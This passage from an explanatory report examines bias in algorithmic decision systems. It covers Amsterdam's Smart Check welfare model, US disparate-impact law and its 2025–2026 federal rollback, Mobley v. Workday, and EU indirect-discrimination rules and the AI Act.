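Before the pilot, Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. They erred in the opposite direction from the first model, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers' process.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that going back to the old process was also a decision, and that the old process has its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents, and pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

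Models are easier to test and correct than human decision-makers, an advantage Kleinberg and colleagues stress in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. An auditor can rerun a model with one detail changed, as the reporters did in Rotterdam. The same test doesn't work on a caseworker, who remembers the file and may not know or admit what influenced the first decision. A designer can also change a model once and have the change apply to every application from the next day, whereas retraining dozens of officials is slow and may not work.

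Smart Check supports half of this argument. Inspection was easy and exposed a bias that the designers had not intended. Correcting the bias was also easy, but the correction did not last. Inspection and correction also depend on access to the model, which most agencies don't give outsiders. A model's mistakes are also more uniform than caseworkers' mistakes, because a model gives the same application the same score every time, while an applicant whom one caseworker distrusts may get a fairer hearing from another.

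The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, and even a perfect correction would not have satisfied it. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop the project. It objected to the use of age and other variables, the lack of democratic control, and the collection of so much personal data for so little benefit. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

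Better statistics can resolve the complaint about age but not the complaint that the system is disproportionate. If 97 of every 100 applicants are honest, the council's objection would stand even if the model's errors were spread equally across groups. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved any design, and he wanted another 12 months to improve the model. He may well have been right about the council, but that is no criticism of its members, who were judging the system's purpose while he was judging its performance. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, takes an intermediate position and would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as sex.

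The council's argument is incomplete, because caseworkers were already screening every application and ending the project spared nobody from suspicion. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the old system also discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. To be consistent with the council's reasoning, the city would have had to investigate fewer people, or at least choose some of them at random, whether caseworkers or an algorithm did the screening. De Zwart suggested using the same skills to build an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied, where a false positive would only mean that somebody received an unnecessary letter.

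## What does the law require when nobody meant to discriminate?

In the United States and the European Union, an employer can be liable for a hiring model that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The employer can defend the model by showing that it serves a real need. American courts still apply this rule, but most of the federal agencies that used to enforce it have stopped.

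### The American test in three steps

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required employees to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white workers, and neither had much to do with how well people did the job. The lower courts found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that the doctrine also exists in housing and credit law.

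Suppose a warehouse company hires 420 of 1,000 applicants, using a model that predicts who will stay for at least a year. It hires 120 of the 400 Black applicants (30 per cent) and 300 of the 600 white applicants (50 per cent), and a rejected applicant sues.

- Disparity. She has to show that a particular practice caused the gap. The impact ratio is 0.60, and chance would almost never produce a gap this large. If nobody can separate the model's effect from that of the recruiters who used it, the statute lets the court treat the whole process as one practice.
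- Business justification. The company has to prove that the model is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It tests the model on staff it hired before it had one. About 273 of every 420 people would stay a year if it picked at random, and 336 if it used the model.
- Less discriminatory alternative. The applicant's expert finds that the model relies heavily on commuting distance, and that Black applicants tend to live further away. A model without that feature would pick 152 Black and 268 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.85, and 332 of them would stay. If the company refuses to switch, it can lose the case.

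The result may depend on the four additional workers the company would have to replace for every 420 it hires using the fairer model. If each replacement costs $5,000, that adds $20,000. The statute does not specify how much an employer has to give up, so both sides would have an argument.

### Accuracy as a defence for the wrong target

The company's defence was reasonable because it actually wanted people to stay. Suppose instead that it had trained the model on supervisors' ratings, and that supervisors rated 70 per cent of white packers "good" but only 50 per cent of Black packers, even though both groups packed the same number of parcels. A model could predict those ratings well, and the company could then present its accuracy as proof that the model is job-related.

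The same label would also distort the third step. If the applicant's expert trained a model on parcels packed, that model would predict the ratings less accurately, so it would look like an inferior alternative. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst worried that the law would excuse many models for roughly this reason, because a model that predicts its target well is easy to defend.

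A court does not have to accept the ratings. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a company's study of its hiring tests partly because it relied on supervisors' rankings, and nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. Under the federal guidelines on hiring tests, adopted in 1978, employers should also check such measures for bias. An applicant can raise these objections only if she finds out what the model was trained to predict, which usually means getting the company's records through a lawsuit.

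### Can correcting for race be disparate treatment?

An employer that discovers a disparity can break the law by removing it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would have lost such a claim.

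Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race. The warehouse company therefore could not keep its model and lower the threshold only for Black applicants. Dropping commuting distance from the model before anyone applies is much easier to defend, because the same rule then applies to every applicant and nobody who has already passed loses that result.

Even that may be risky if the Justice Department is right. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel that called the federal hiring guidelines unconstitutional, argues that a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. The opinion also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparity can be evidence of a discriminatory motive, but it does not explain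 how an employer should look for such an alternative without acting on racial outcomes. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion had complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

Correcting a faulty label avoids most of this problem. A company that replaces supervisors' ratings with the number of parcels each worker packs gets a better measure of what it wants, and it would have reason to make the change even if all its applicants were of one race.

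### The case against disparate-impact liability

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that the law should treat people as individuals. The Office of Legal Counsel, quoting an earlier Supreme Court case, says the Constitution guarantees "equal laws, not equal results". Opponents also argue that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another. If each disparity exposes an employer to a lawsuit, the employer's safest course is to eliminate disparities, by quotas if necessary. The government would then be causing private employers to discriminate by race, which it may not do itself.

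The opinion proposes keeping disparate impact as a way to uncover probable intent, and it interprets each step of the test to serve that purpose.

| Step | Usual reading of the statute | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes it | The same, but with facts showing the cause from the first complaint onwards |
| Justification | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice only has to be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and common tests are presumed job-related |
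| Alternative | The applicant identifies one with less disparity that serves the employer's legitimate needs | It must work equally well, including in its cost and other burdens |

The warehouse company would very probably win under the rules in the right-hand column. Predicting who will stay is a rational aim, and a loss of four workers would show that the alternative is not equally effective. The company might also win if it used the supervisors' ratings, since using them is not irrational.

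### The case for it

Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), including two former chairs, disputed the opinion in a July statement, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII was never only about motive, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They add that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and cites no evidence that the established reading pressures employers into race-based decisions.

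The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion also misdescribes the standard of proof, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They say the doctrine stops employers from excluding groups "arbitrarily and unjustifiably". An employer with a good reason for its practice can keep it, however large the disparity. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* argues that qualified people lose jobs because of credit checks, limits on commuting distance and AI reviews of CVs that have nothing to do with the work. The former EEOC leaders call the doctrine "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems.

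The opponents have a point about incentives, and *Ricci* shows that an employer can react badly to a disparity. But one case does not show how often this happens, and the second and third steps exist so that an employer with a useful test does not have to resort to quotas. The opinion's reading also fits *Griggs* poorly. Its lawyers answer that the power company had a history of segregation and probably intended to discriminate, but the Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no such intent.

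Under a test for probable intent, a designer who chose a bad label in good faith would usually escape liability.

### Executive Order 14281 and the federal agencies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. Its stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order tells every agency to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases and existing settlements, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, which is critical of the order, says that it also pushes agencies to seek the removal of court orders already won on disparate-impact grounds.

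An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies can change their own regulations and choose their cases.

- Employment. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. After the Justice Department's opinion it withdrew its guidance on affirmative action and, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) reported in October, on criminal records. Its repeal of the 1978 hiring guidelines had by then gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The repeal would not stop other agencies from applying the guidelines, the National Law Review notes.
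- Justice. In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) described the same step in July.
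- Housing. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts.
- Consumer credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. By June it had rolled back its fair-lending rule and was withdrawing older advice to lenders as outdated, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

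The Federal Trade Commission, which brought the Rite Aid case, gave up disparate-impact cases in August. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that alleging discrimination without intent exceeds its authority.

### What private claimants can still do

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and courts will apply the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents. A rejected applicant has to file a complaint with the EEOC first, but can go to court even if the agency does nothing. Tenants and home buyers can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

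Borrowers are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact, and a lender can now cite the regulator's view that it does not.

The largest gap is under Title VI. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under that law, so only federal agencies could act. Where an agency has deleted its disparate-impact rule, a patient or student harmed by an unintentionally biased model has no disparate-impact claim under Title VI, although another statute may apply.

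Private lawsuits also cannot easily replace an agency's investigators. An applicant sees her own rejection but not the other 999 applications.

### State laws

Some states have gone further than federal law. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, the same month the Justice Department removed its own. The New Jersey rules cover housing and lending as well as employment, and explicitly address automated tools. California's employment regulations have applied to automated decision systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep relevant records for four years, which would help investigators, whose cases often fail because files are missing. They also make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as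 a proxy for protected groups.

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparate impact. Legislators first postponed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and concentrates on notice, explanations and human review. Under it, someone who is refused a loan should learn more about the reason, but the lender will have no general duty to look for disparities.

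Massachusetts also used its own older consumer and lending law against Earnest, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. Federal officials may try to override some of these rules. The 2025 executive order told the attorney general to examine whether federal law pre-empts state disparate-impact rules, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

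### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched private case is against Workday, a software vendor. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

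Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could still be liable as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly handed part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

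In the latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, the judge rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law did not apply to people elsewhere who sought jobs outside the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she did so because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's Californian headquarters. At an earlier hearing she had called the argument "odd", since it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In the ruling she also allowed the plaintiffs to proceed with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps, but she dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

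None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Workday denies it and says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

If only employers could be liable, Mobley would have had to bring more than 100 cases, each against a company that held records of its own applicants and perhaps knew little about the model. The vendor can examine results across its customers and correct a fault for all of them. But customers may set their own requirements and cut-offs, so a vendor should not automatically be liable for every disparity its software produces. The agency theory allows for this because it bases the vendor's liability on what the employer delegated.

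### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary".

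Once the rejected warehouse applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate. Keeping staff is a legitimate aim, and the model is an appropriate means if it predicts who will stay. The company would have more difficulty proving that the model is necessary, because a model without commuting distance does nearly as well. In the United States the applicant has to prove that such an alternative exists, while in Europe the employer has to justify not using it.

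In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the European Court of Justice held that if nobody outside a company could understand its pay system and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to an opaque model. In *Meister* in 2012, however, the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer.

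EU directives prohibit racial discrimination at work, in social protection and in housing, but prohibit discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation only at work. The racial directive does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, the characteristic that Amsterdam tested, unless nationality is a proxy for ethnic origin.

### The AI Act and sensitive data

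Discrimination law applies after someone has suffered a disadvantage or can show that they would. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers to act before a system goes into use. It classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 10, the training data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them.

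The article also requires them to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A hospital supplier that had to write down "spending represents need" might have noticed the problem with its label, though it could also have written this down and used the label anyway.

Testing for bias often requires data whose use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts, such as data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data, not share it with others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These special restrictions do not cover sex and age, so a company can test for bias on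 those grounds more easily.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but appear to have been postponed. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on new dates: 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit models, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The ban on indirect discrimination applies in the meantime.

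### When the disadvantage follows income

Title VII does not mention income, and the Supreme Court held in 1973 that poverty does not receive the same constitutional protection as race. A person who gets a lower score from a model for being poor therefore usually has to argue that the model also disadvantages a protected group, which requires data on race or sex. Tenants with housing vouchers made this kind of argument against SafeRent.

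Some laws do prohibit discrimination based on economic circumstances. The American credit statute forbids lenders to discriminate against people because their income comes from public assistance, and some states and cities forbid landlords to reject tenants because they pay with vouchers. Since 2016, France has prohibited discrimination based on "particular vulnerability" resulting from a person's economic situation. The European Convention on Human Rights lists property and social origin among its prohibited grounds for discrimination, but a claimant can invoke them only in connection with another Convention right.

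Procedural rights can be more useful because they belong to everyone. American lenders have to give their main reasons for refusing credit. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that the German credit bureau SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on its score, which gives applicants the right to contest the decision and have a person review it. These rights don't oblige anyone to build a fairer model, but applicants who learn why they were refused can at least point out if the reason is wrong.

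A court has also used privacy law to stop a system. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods, to combine data from many agencies and flag people for possible fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it because the system was too opaque to justify such an intrusion into private life. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had disadvantaged a protected group.
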